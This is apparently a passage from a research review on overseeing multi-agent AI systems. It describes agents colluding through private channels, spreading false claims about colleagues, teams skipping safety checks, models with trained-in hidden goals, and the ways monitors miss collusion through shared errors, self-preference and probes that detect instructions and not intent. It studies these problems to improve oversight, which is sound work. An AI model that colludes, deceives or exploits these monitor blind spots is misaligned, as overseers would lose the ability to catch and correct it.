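The game is unusual mainly because its agents can satisfy the rule only by rejecting everything, whereas most reviewers can open the file if they want to. The closest parallels are workplaces where following the rule is possible but impractical, such as the busy Punjab National Bank branch where staff shared passwords, or one where a reviewer receives more requests than anyone could read. An organisation can check its own arrangements for the same conflict by counting how often a monitor would be marked down for following the rule exactly.

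### Private channels between agents

Agents that never accept unverified work might still make private arrangements. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a team of agents that divide up work, such as the tasks in a software project, for the benefit of the whole team. The researchers gave two agents a private channel and did not suggest that they use it against the others. As in the OpenAI incident, no agent had the job of checking another.

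Nakamura and colleagues measured collusion in two ways. A judge model read the messages and scored them from 0 to 5. The researchers also calculated how much each agent lost by not making its best available choice. They defined the pair's advantage as how much less the pair lost than their teammates, a measure that depends only on what the agents did.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's score by an average of 0.51, with an uncertainty range of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the range ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as would be expected by chance. The researchers use the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude but often don't act on the plan.

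Some of the messages may not show collusion at all. In one private message that the paper reproduces, an agent claims a poster task that suits its skills and proposes that it and the other agent avoid duplicating work. Honest colleagues might say the same. An auditor who judges by messages risks false alarms of this kind. One who judges by actions can miss a plan that failed or mistake luck for a conspiracy. An auditor would therefore want messages and actions to agree before accusing anyone.

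The researchers ran 50 trials instead of 10 for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, and did find a higher advantage for the pair. They chose that model because its first results were high, so they treat the finding as exploratory.

Monitoring the private channel helped when the two agents did have instructions to favour themselves. A monitor built on the same model as the agents, GPT-5.4-Mini, read their private messages and reported any coordination to the whole team. The pair's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4 over 40 trials. Shared training evidently did not stop this monitor from reporting, but it could read the evidence directly and had an easy task. It had to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, so it would also have flagged harmless planning.

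In another test, some agents falsely claimed that a colleague was unavailable. Other agents believed the claim in 8 of 40 cases. When they could see a record of the colleague's true availability, they believed it in none of 40 cases, even though the false messages continued.

### Agents that check less in a team

A team can also fail to check its work without any rule-breaking or private arrangement. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One assignment was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between missing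 too many cases and overspending.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A team's behaviour on one task therefore poorly predicted its behaviour on another.

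The researchers' main explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to fix the problem once they found it. Each programmer had one piece of the program to write, and the danger to patients became visible only when someone ran the whole program.

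In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, where the result could be due to chance. Srinivasan and colleagues observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, so even the 84% figure does not prove that less checking caused the harm. They also had another Claude model label the transcripts, which could have introduced errors.

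Adding reviewers did not reliably stop unsafe programs from getting through, even though the agents were not trying to cheat. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. No piece of work could go forward without approval, which is the usual form of separation of duties. They also tried telling reviewers to test the safety of the whole system. Each reviewer may have taken responsibility for only one piece, just as each programmer did.

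In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and made one programmer responsible for making sure that it did. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. It also worked on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, for which it closed only part of the gap. All five models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models might respond differently.

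This remedy conflicts with separation of duties. The safety lead could change any file in the project, so it both did the work and decided whether the work was good enough. That was harmless in an experiment where every agent was trying to help, but nobody could have stopped a lead with an unwanted aim. An organisation could let the lead block a release without letting it edit the files, or require someone outside the team to approve its changes. Srinivasan and colleagues tested neither option on the programming tasks, and removing the lead's power to fix problems might also remove much of the benefit.

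## How often AI models make the same mistakes

A monitor that reads all the evidence can still approve bad work if it makes the same mistake as the actor. This would be rare if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. To test whether models' mistakes are related, researchers give many models the same questions and compare their wrong answers.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are usually right. Suppose each answers 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 1%. In a third of the cases where both are wrong, they pick the same wrong option, so they agree on about 81.3% of the questions. Two models that are right only 60% of the time would agree on 41.3%.

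Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a chance-adjusted score:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A score of zero means two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a score of one means they always agree. If the two 90% models agree on 89% of the questions, their score is (0.89 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.41. The two 60% models would get almost the same score if they agreed on 65% of the questions.

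The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options do not count as complete opposites. It also assumes that unrelated models would spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, so one very tempting wrong answer will raise the similarity score of almost any pair. This makes it harder to tell why two models are similar, but a monitor that shares a mistake will miss it whatever the reason.

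### The 2025 studies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%.

Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points on HELM. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard, but Kim and colleagues could not test the effect of architecture on HELM because many of its models are proprietary. Their regression also implies that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often on HELM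 and 5 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

Public information can also fail to show how similar two models are. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared each model only with models from other developers. This weakens the case that better monitors will solve the problem. However, both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. The newer studies use different questions and measures, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

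### What a correlation of 0.25 costs

In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana compared 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. The models judged whether the same claims were true, and the researchers counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false one. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.25.

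If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of bad items that two checks miss, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two checks each miss 10% of bad items and their errors are independent, both will miss 1% of bad items. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, that share rises by 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.25 percentage points, to 3.25%, so more than three times as many bad items get through.

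When the two checks have the same miss rate, this formula matches the one for collusion between a preparer and a checker, with ρ in place of *c*. With a correlation of 0.25, as many errors therefore get past both checks as if the second checker made unrelated mistakes but deliberately passed a quarter of what the first one missed.

Either halving the correlation to 0.125 or halving the second check's own miss rate to 5% would reduce the joint miss rate to about 2.1%. Improving the monitor may well be easier than finding one that makes different mistakes.

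Gorbett and colleagues also tested *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With the text answers adjusted to accept as many claims as the probes did, two models' text answers were both wrong on 13.3% of the false claims, and their probes were both wrong on 9.1%. The probes' errors were slightly more correlated, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for text, even though two models can reach the same answer by different internal routes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, partly because they had learned from labelled examples and the text answers had not.

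The models judged fixed claims, which is easier to study than one model reviewing another's work. Gorbett and colleagues point out that errors may be more correlated in such reviews.

### Finding shared errors without known answers

An organisation usually doesn't know which of its monitor's approvals were mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this problem by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they must share an error, and researchers can count it without knowing which claim is true.

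The test misses any case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because this looks the same as two correct answers. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test shows that at least 6% of the pairs contain a shared error but does not detect the other 4%.

Once the text answers' tendency to say "yes" was removed, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the test could prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. Because the test gives only a minimum, a low result doesn't show that shared errors are rare. A model that has learned to keep its answers consistent will rarely contradict itself, even if it is often wrong.

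The researchers also tried to find the individual claims behind the errors. Of the 10% of jointly accepted claims about which the probes were least certain, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random sample. Selecting claims this way doesn't require knowing beforehand which ones are true, although training the probes does require labelled examples. A detector trained on shared errors from other datasets did worse than ranking claims by the probes' uncertainty, so an organisation probably shouldn't buy a detector that the vendor has tested only on other kinds of work.

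### Whether a larger panel helps

Another response to shared error is to add more monitors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

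independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges one added, the total would never exceed 2.6.

Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence than it looked. The nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and about 29 of those answers, or 9%, were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. A person who reviewed every item the judges disagreed on would have found about 90% of the panel's mistakes but would have had to read 68% of the items. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, so the workload should be lighter where most cases are clear.

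People make correlated mistakes too. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth between four and six independent judges on the same kinds of task. This may overstate how independent people's judgments are, because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing labels at random for each item, which hides any tendency for particular individuals to err together. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini also had a higher average correlation (0.77) than is typical for human forecasters (0.1 to 0.3).

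Majority voting can even reject a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Letting any monitor send a case for review would make better use of a minority's correct answers than a vote, but would also raise more false alarms.

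Correlations between pairs also understate how often every model in a large panel is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2% of the total, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number, but all the models seem to fail on some problems for the same reason.

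### Whether another model family helps

Three of the 2026 studies compare errors within and across model families. The table shows the average correlation between two models' errors.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
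| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Using models from different families lowers the correlation in every row, but never by more than 0.10. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference between same-family and different-family pairs among 15 small models that estimated quantities. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different developers. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

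Using models from different families has even less effect on missed errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured the share of false claims that both models' probes accepted. When the models came from different families instead of the same one, this share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the particular pair of models matters far more than whether they come from the same family.

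It may be possible to pick models that make different mistakes by comparing their ordinary writing. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how much better a computer can compress two models' responses together than separately, which indicates how much structure the responses share. Across 38 models, pairs with less shared structure shared fewer wrong answers, but the relationship was modest. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other groups of similar ability. This is a useful gain for a method that needs no answer key, but Tieman and Markou did not test it on agents that use tools.

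### Judges that favour familiar text

A model judging a related model may also be too lenient, even if it doesn't make the same factual mistake. Li and colleagues found that judges favoured student models they had helped to train. Goel and colleagues found that judges more generally favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

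Shared errors explain some of this. A judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially models from the judge's own developer.

Newer models still favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 medical questions and rank all eight answers to each. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Physicians had not yet finished their review, so it is unclear how much the models overrated their own answers and how much the other models underrated them.

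Hiding who wrote each answer barely changed the average preference, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the actor's name from its work is therefore unlikely to make a monitor impartial.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges from four older open-weight families favoured answers from other models in their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, even though no judge saw its own answers. Judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. Familiarity may therefore cause much of the bias, although the study cannot prove it.

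Judges do not always favour models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured smaller models from their own families, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than the other judges were. All these studies also concern the quality of answers, and a monitor that favours an actor's style might still report it for stealing data.

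### Traits that pass between related models

Two models can also come to share a preference through training data that seems unrelated to it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes this effect, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called *subliminal learning*. A "teacher" model that preferred a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a "student" built on the same base model often had the same preference, although nothing in the data mentioned animals. The original experiments found no such transfer between models that started from different random weights.

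Tang and colleagues found that preferences can transfer between different models, but usually much more weakly than between identical ones. When the teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of training runs gave the student a stronger preference than any comparison student had, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of less than one point. The largest increase in these runs was still 61 points, so these differences do not reliably prevent transfer.

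Some researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed it in Qwen and Gemma models but found almost no effect in Ministral. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training all the weights of a small model.

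For oversight, the risk arises when a developer trains a monitor on text that the actor wrote, for instance to teach it what normal work looks like. If both are built on the same base model, the monitor might pick up some of the actor's preferences, and searching the text for suspicious content would not reveal them. Most of this evidence concerns traits such as favourite animals, which are very different from a willingness to hide misconduct. Still, it seems sensible to build the monitor on a different base model and train it on text from other sources.

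### What a monitor from another developer gains and costs

The strongest reasons to use another developer's model as the monitor are probably the hardest to measure. It is less likely to have acquired the same unwanted aim as the actor in training, and less likely to approve the actor's work because it resembles its own. It also shares slightly fewer errors with the actor, but using a slightly weaker monitor can cancel out that benefit.

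Suppose an actor and a monitor from the same family each miss 10% of bad items, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, as with one type of probe in the study by Gorbett and colleagues. Then 4.2% of bad items get past both. A monitor from another family with the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. But if the new monitor misses 15% of bad items, 4.3% get past both, which is no better than with the original monitor.

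Using a second model also has practical drawbacks. The organisation may have to send confidential logs to a second company or run an open-weight model itself, and someone has to maintain two sets of instructions and test both models whenever either changes. Timing also matters, because in Cahyono's game a newcomer running on a different model often learned the lax habit from the agent that stayed.

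It therefore makes sense for an organisation to test several monitors on its own work and count the planted errors that both the actor and each monitor miss. With 500 planted errors, about 21 would get past the same-family pair in the example and about 17 past the equally accurate mixed pair, a difference too small to tell the pairs apart. Detecting it would take several thousand planted errors, but a few hundred could still rule out the worst pairs.

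### Why low shared error does not rule out collusion

Tests of shared error use questions on which neither model gains anything by being wrong. If two models' errors on such a test are unrelated, their honest mistakes are probably unrelated too. The result doesn't show what the models would do if approving a bad act served a goal they shared, or if one offered the other something in return.

A colluding monitor can score as well as an honest one on an ordinary test, just as a colluding employee who checks payments would still stop the ones planted as a test. A high rate of shared errors isn't a sign of collusion, since the Google and Writer models gave nearly identical wrong answers without any opportunity to cooperate.

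The two problems may still be connected. Goel and colleagues suggest that similarity could help several agents cooperate, but also scheme together. Two models that reason differently would probably find it harder to predict each other's choices than two copies of one model would, but this advantage could disappear once the models can send each other messages. To find out whether a particular pair would collude, an organisation has to test it on cases where the actor or the monitor would gain from letting bad work through.

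## How well tools detect colluding AI agents

Two agents that collude in private may leave no sign of it in the messages a monitor reads, so several research groups have looked for collusion in the agents' internal activity. They used the same kind of probe that Gorbett and colleagues trained to predict whether a claim was true. The first results were close to perfect, but later in 2026 a study with a better comparison group found that the probes mostly detected which agents had been instructed to collude.

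### From one agent's score to a suspected group

As a language model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To train a probe for collusion, researchers record these numbers from colluding and honest agents and fit a weight to each one, so that the weighted sum, which is the agent's score, tends to be high for colluders. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) record the activations at the end of each public message in three of the model's 40 layers and average the three scores. They then rescale the average so that a score of 3 means three standard deviations above a normal message.

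Suppose four agents score 2.9, 2.5, 0.3 and −0.1. The simplest way to judge the group is by its highest score, which works if one colluder stands out. Another method subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 2.7 − 0.1 = 2.6. This method assumes that exactly two agents are colluding.

Mohsin and Rahman also adapt a method that does not need to know the number of colluders. For every possible set of suspects, it calculates

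(suspects' average − others' average) / √(1/*a* + 1/*b*),

where *a* is the number of suspects and *b* the number of other agents. The square root makes sets of different sizes comparable. In the example, the result is 2.6 for the two highest scorers together, and about 1.7 for either the highest scorer alone or the top three. The method therefore names the top two as suspects and gives the group a risk of 2.6. An alarm goes off if the risk exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set by running the method on honest groups and choosing how many false alarms to allow.

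### The first results

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduced NARCBench, a set of tests for tools that detect collusion. In its main test, four agents discuss a case and vote between two options. In half of the 100 runs, two of the agents have a private instruction to steer the vote and a private channel for planning how.

The usual measure of success is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gets 0.5, and ranking every collusive run above every honest run gets 1. NARCBench's probes reached 1.00 on the committee test with all four models tried, even though each probe was tested on subject areas it had not been trained on.

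The probes also detected collusion well in blackjack, where one agent used ordinary-sounding table talk to tell another how favourable the remaining cards were. The best method for each model scored 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, which read the conversation and was given a few committee runs as examples, caught only 11 of 20 collusive runs.

AUROC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it covers every threshold, including ones with far too many false alarms. On six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code and framing news stories, the best NARCBench method with one Llama model caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Mohsin and Rahman reanalysed the released data for these tasks, the best methods had respectable AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.85 but a recall of only 17% to 23%. Even those figures are rough, because there were at most 36 honest runs to test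 on, so a 1% false-alarm rate meant no false alarms.

*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AcMAS, a tool that averages the activations of honest agents and flags any agent whose activations differ too much from that average. About 50 honest examples are enough to build the average. Across five datasets, AcMAS had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.995, recall between 92% and 95%, and a false-alarm rate between 4% and 7%.

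In these tests, the researchers created the bad agents by tampering with their prompts, tool results or memories, and the agents had not agreed with each other on anything. The results are therefore good evidence that AcMAS can find a hijacked agent, but only indirect evidence about whether it can detect collusion.

### Agents that refuse to collude

Every colluder in NARCBench had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could get a perfect score just by detecting the instruction.

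NARCBench's developers anticipated part of this objection. *Detecting Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, a post about their first results, reports that they varied the agents' names and the style of the instructions, and gave some honest agents forceful personalities. They also trained a probe to tell two random groups of honest agents apart, and it did no better than chance. These steps make it less likely that the probes relied on a particular phrase, but they can't show whether the probes detected that an agent had received an instruction or that it was acting on it.

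Mohsin and Rahman built a benchmark that they report contains 2,500 committee episodes and 1,476 code-review episodes. The paper's breakdown lists more committee episodes, with 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 honest episodes in the main comparison alone. Between three and eight agents, all running on Qwen3-14B, discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. In the collusive episodes, at least one agent has a private instruction to push the option that the evidence does not support. The colluders all voted for that option in 412 of the 1,000 attempts.

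The honest episodes include several kinds of agents that resemble colluders. Some coordinate in private for a good reason, and others openly admit that they prefer one option. The most informative group gets the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, word for word, plus a note that they have decided not to go along. They then tell the others in the private channel that they won't take part. These agents resemble an employee who turns down a side payment. A fraud detector that flagged everyone who had received an offer would wrongly flag that employee too.

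### Scoring after the vote

NARCBench's committee test scores each run after the vote, when a detector can already see the result. Mohsin and Rahman show how much this helps with a rule that uses no AI and flags an episode if anyone voted for the colluders' option. The rule's AUROC was 0.990, because successful collusion always produces such votes and honest committees rarely do.

This rule catches nothing before the vote because it has no evidence to use. AI judges that read the conversation scored 0.97 after the vote but 0.67 before it. An organisation usually wants to stop a bad decision, so the score before the vote is the relevant one. Mohsin and Rahman also count failed attempts as collusion. Leaving them out would be like testing a bank's fraud controls only on thefts that succeeded.

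### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

A probe trained like NARCBench's, on colluders and ordinary honest agents, could not tell colluders from agents that refused to collude (its AUROC was 0.46, no better than chance). Mohsin and Rahman's version of AcMAS flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that coordinated for honest reasons.

The result for AcMAS is weaker evidence against the tool than it looks. Xu and colleagues designed it to find agents that have received malicious input, which includes refusers. Mohsin and Rahman also had to rebuild the tool from its description because its code was not public, and their version flagged 19% of ordinary agents, far more than the original did.

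The obvious remedy is to include refusers among the honest training examples. A probe trained this way caught 86% of attempts before the vote at a 1% false-alarm rate, and separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. But the two groups' prompts still differed by the note about refusing, so the probe could have learned to detect that note.

To check, Mohsin and Rahman deleted the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again. AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell less in three repetitions, to 0.75 on the code reviews and to 0.80 and 0.77 with two larger models. The deletion may exaggerate the drop somewhat, since the probe was not trained on this kind of input.

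Other results support this. The probe still raised an alarm in 59% of the episodes in which agents got the instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the colluders' option. A version that ran during the discussion usually raised its alarm in the same round that the instruction arrived. Using the probe's scores, the method for naming suspects also identified exactly the right agents before the vote, but on this benchmark that mostly means identifying who got the instruction.

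*What Happens When a Collusion Probe Only Finds a Thin Signal* reports a related problem from a much smaller experiment with NARCBench's prompts. A probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.66, while a simple word counter clearly separated the colluding prompts from the honest ones. The words that best distinguished them named the option that the colluders had to push, and these words did not appear in the honest instructions.

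A tool that detects the instruction can still be useful. A company wants to know if someone is offering its employees bribes, even if they refuse them. Similarly, an alarm could reveal that someone has slipped a malicious instruction into a document that an agent read. Punishing or replacing an agent on that evidence alone would be a mistake. An organisation that can read the agents' prompts itself has little need for a probe to find an instruction there.

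### Comparing probes with monitors that read text

Probes have an unfair advantage over a monitor that reads only the public discussion. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote, leaving such a monitor almost nothing to find. The best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build from what each agent argued for in each round caught 5% of the committee attempts, compared with 86% for the probe trained with refusers. It caught 36% in the code reviews, where more of the argument was public.

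The gap therefore mostly reflects what each tool had access to, and is little evidence of how well a text monitor interprets what it reads. Giving a text monitor the agents' private messages might close much of the gap with far less work than installing a probe.

Most of these invisible attempts also failed. They made up 19% of the successful attempts, which implies that about 14% of invisible attempts succeeded, compared with nearly 80% of visible ones. Colluders who wanted to win a vote usually had to argue for their option at some point. A text monitor can read these arguments in most of the harmful cases, although honest agents argue for bad options too.

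### A probe trained on free choices

If every agent gets the same instruction, a probe cannot use the instruction to tell them apart. Mohsin and Rahman therefore gave agents the colluders' instruction and invitation, but added that they could decide for themselves whether to join. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. The researchers trained a probe to separate the refusers from the 674 clearest joiners.

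On new scenarios, the probe ranked joiners above refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers used it on the original colluders and refusers with the instruction deleted, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe. At 0.73, the new probe would still rank a refuser above a colluder about one time in four. Without the instruction, the two groups differ only in what they wrote, so some of the 0.73 may come from clues in the public messages that a careful reader could also find.

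The free-choice probe works much less well as an alarm, catching 19% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding more kinds of honest agent to its training raised this to 45%, but the researchers describe that version as exploratory. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated in private for honest reasons, so it seems to have learned partly to detect any private agreement. Training on more joiners did not help.

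### A goal trained into the weights

Agents can also share an aim that appears in no prompt because they acquired it in training. Reading the prompts or watching the private channel would not reveal this aim until the agents acted on it.

Mohsin and Rahman imitated this by training copies of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and other copies on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. All the copies then joined committees with the same honest instructions. The copies with the implanted goal voted for the unsupported option 96% of the time, and the others never did.

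Both newer probes could tell the copies apart, although neither had been trained on a model with an implanted goal. AUROC was 0.995 for the probe trained with refusers and 0.93 for the free-choice probe. Both did nearly as well on messages written before any of these agents had argued for the option in public.

The thresholds, however, did not carry over. The probe trained with refusers flagged every committee with an implanted goal, but also 21% of those with honestly trained copies and 28% of those with the unaltered model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the committees with an implanted goal. Someone using either probe would have to reset its threshold for the model being monitored.

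The test is encouraging but narrow. It covers ten scenarios, and the researchers deliberately trained the goal into the model using colluders' own words. The probes may be responding to the style of those words rather than to the goal. A goal that emerged unnoticed during ordinary training might look quite different inside the model.

Mohsin and Rahman interpret the probes as mainly detecting an active goal of colluding that the agent has not refused. In one experiment, they erased the direction that the probe measures from the colluders' activations, and collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use whatever the probe measures, so the probe is less likely to have picked up something irrelevant.

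### How many alarms would be real

About a third of the episodes in the benchmark's main comparison are attempts at collusion. The share would presumably be far smaller in ordinary use, so most alarms could be false, as with ACFE's warning signs and the bidding screens.

Suppose one episode in 1,000 is collusive, and an organisation uses the free-choice probe with 45% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 are collusive and the probe catches 45 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest episodes. Only 45 of the 1,044 alarms, about 4%, are real. In general, if *q* is the share of episodes that are collusive, *R* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

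*qR* / [*qR* + (1 − *q*)*f*].

When collusion is this rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than recall. Catching every collusive episode would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 9%. A stricter threshold, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, cut the probe's recall to 24% but would make about 19% of alarms real. Mohsin and Rahman measured that false-alarm rate on 3,894 honest episodes, so it is based on about four false alarms. A tool with roughly the figures reported for AcMAS, 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, would do worse: if collusion were equally rare, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

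In this test, 4% of flagged episodes are collusive, which is too low to justify shutting agents down automatically but may be good enough for choosing what to audit. A flagged episode is about 43 times as likely to be collusive as an average one. By examining all 1,044 flagged episodes, about 1% of the total, a team would find 45 of the 100 collusive ones.

Waiting for repeated alarms could help where the same agents work together for a long time. If colluding agents collude in every episode and alarms are independent, then about two thirds of the groups that set off an alarm in both of two episodes would be colluding, though this rule would catch only 20% of colluding groups. But false alarms probably aren't independent, because an honest pair that coordinates in private is likely to set off the probe repeatedly for the same innocent reason.

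The false-alarm rate can also change with the type of work. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe trained with refusers from committees to code reviews, its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2.5%. Moving from code reviews to committees raised the rate to 4%. An organisation can correct this by resetting the threshold using its own honest episodes, without needing examples of collusion.

### Learning from known culprits

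ACFE's list of warning signs comes only from employees who had been caught, and auditors' screens for bidding rings have a similar weakness. Researchers train probes on AI agents that are even less typical of colluders, because the researchers told them to collude. The recall they measure is therefore for instructed collusion.

AI researchers have a considerable advantage in measuring false accusations. Nobody keeps a list of clerks who quietly turned down a bribe, but Mohsin and Rahman could create hundreds of agents that refused to collude and count how many the probe accused.

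In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) try to detect collusion without labelled examples, which they point out exist only for tactics that someone anticipated. Their method translates each agent's activations into words the model is inclined to use, and looks for a pair of agents that share more of these words with each other than with the rest of the group. On NARCBench's committee test it had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.99 for probes trained on labelled examples.

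With four agents, the method can split them into two pairs, one of which is colluding, but it can't tell which pair. It found the right split in 99% of the committee runs it flagged. However, the colluding pair was also the only pair with a private instruction and a private conversation, so the two agents would have had words in common even if both had refused to collude, a case Molinari and Bettineschi did not test.

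Their method also assumes that honest agents all have the same role. On NARCBench tasks with different roles, such as a developer and three reviewers, it did no better than chance (0.52). This is a serious limitation for overseeing an actor and a monitor, which have different jobs by design.

Collusion that nobody ordered is harder to test. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, which introduced NARCBench, tested five probing methods on a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which agents start accepting each other's work without the required log. Three of the methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50 on released episodes of the same game, while a simple word counter scored 0.89.

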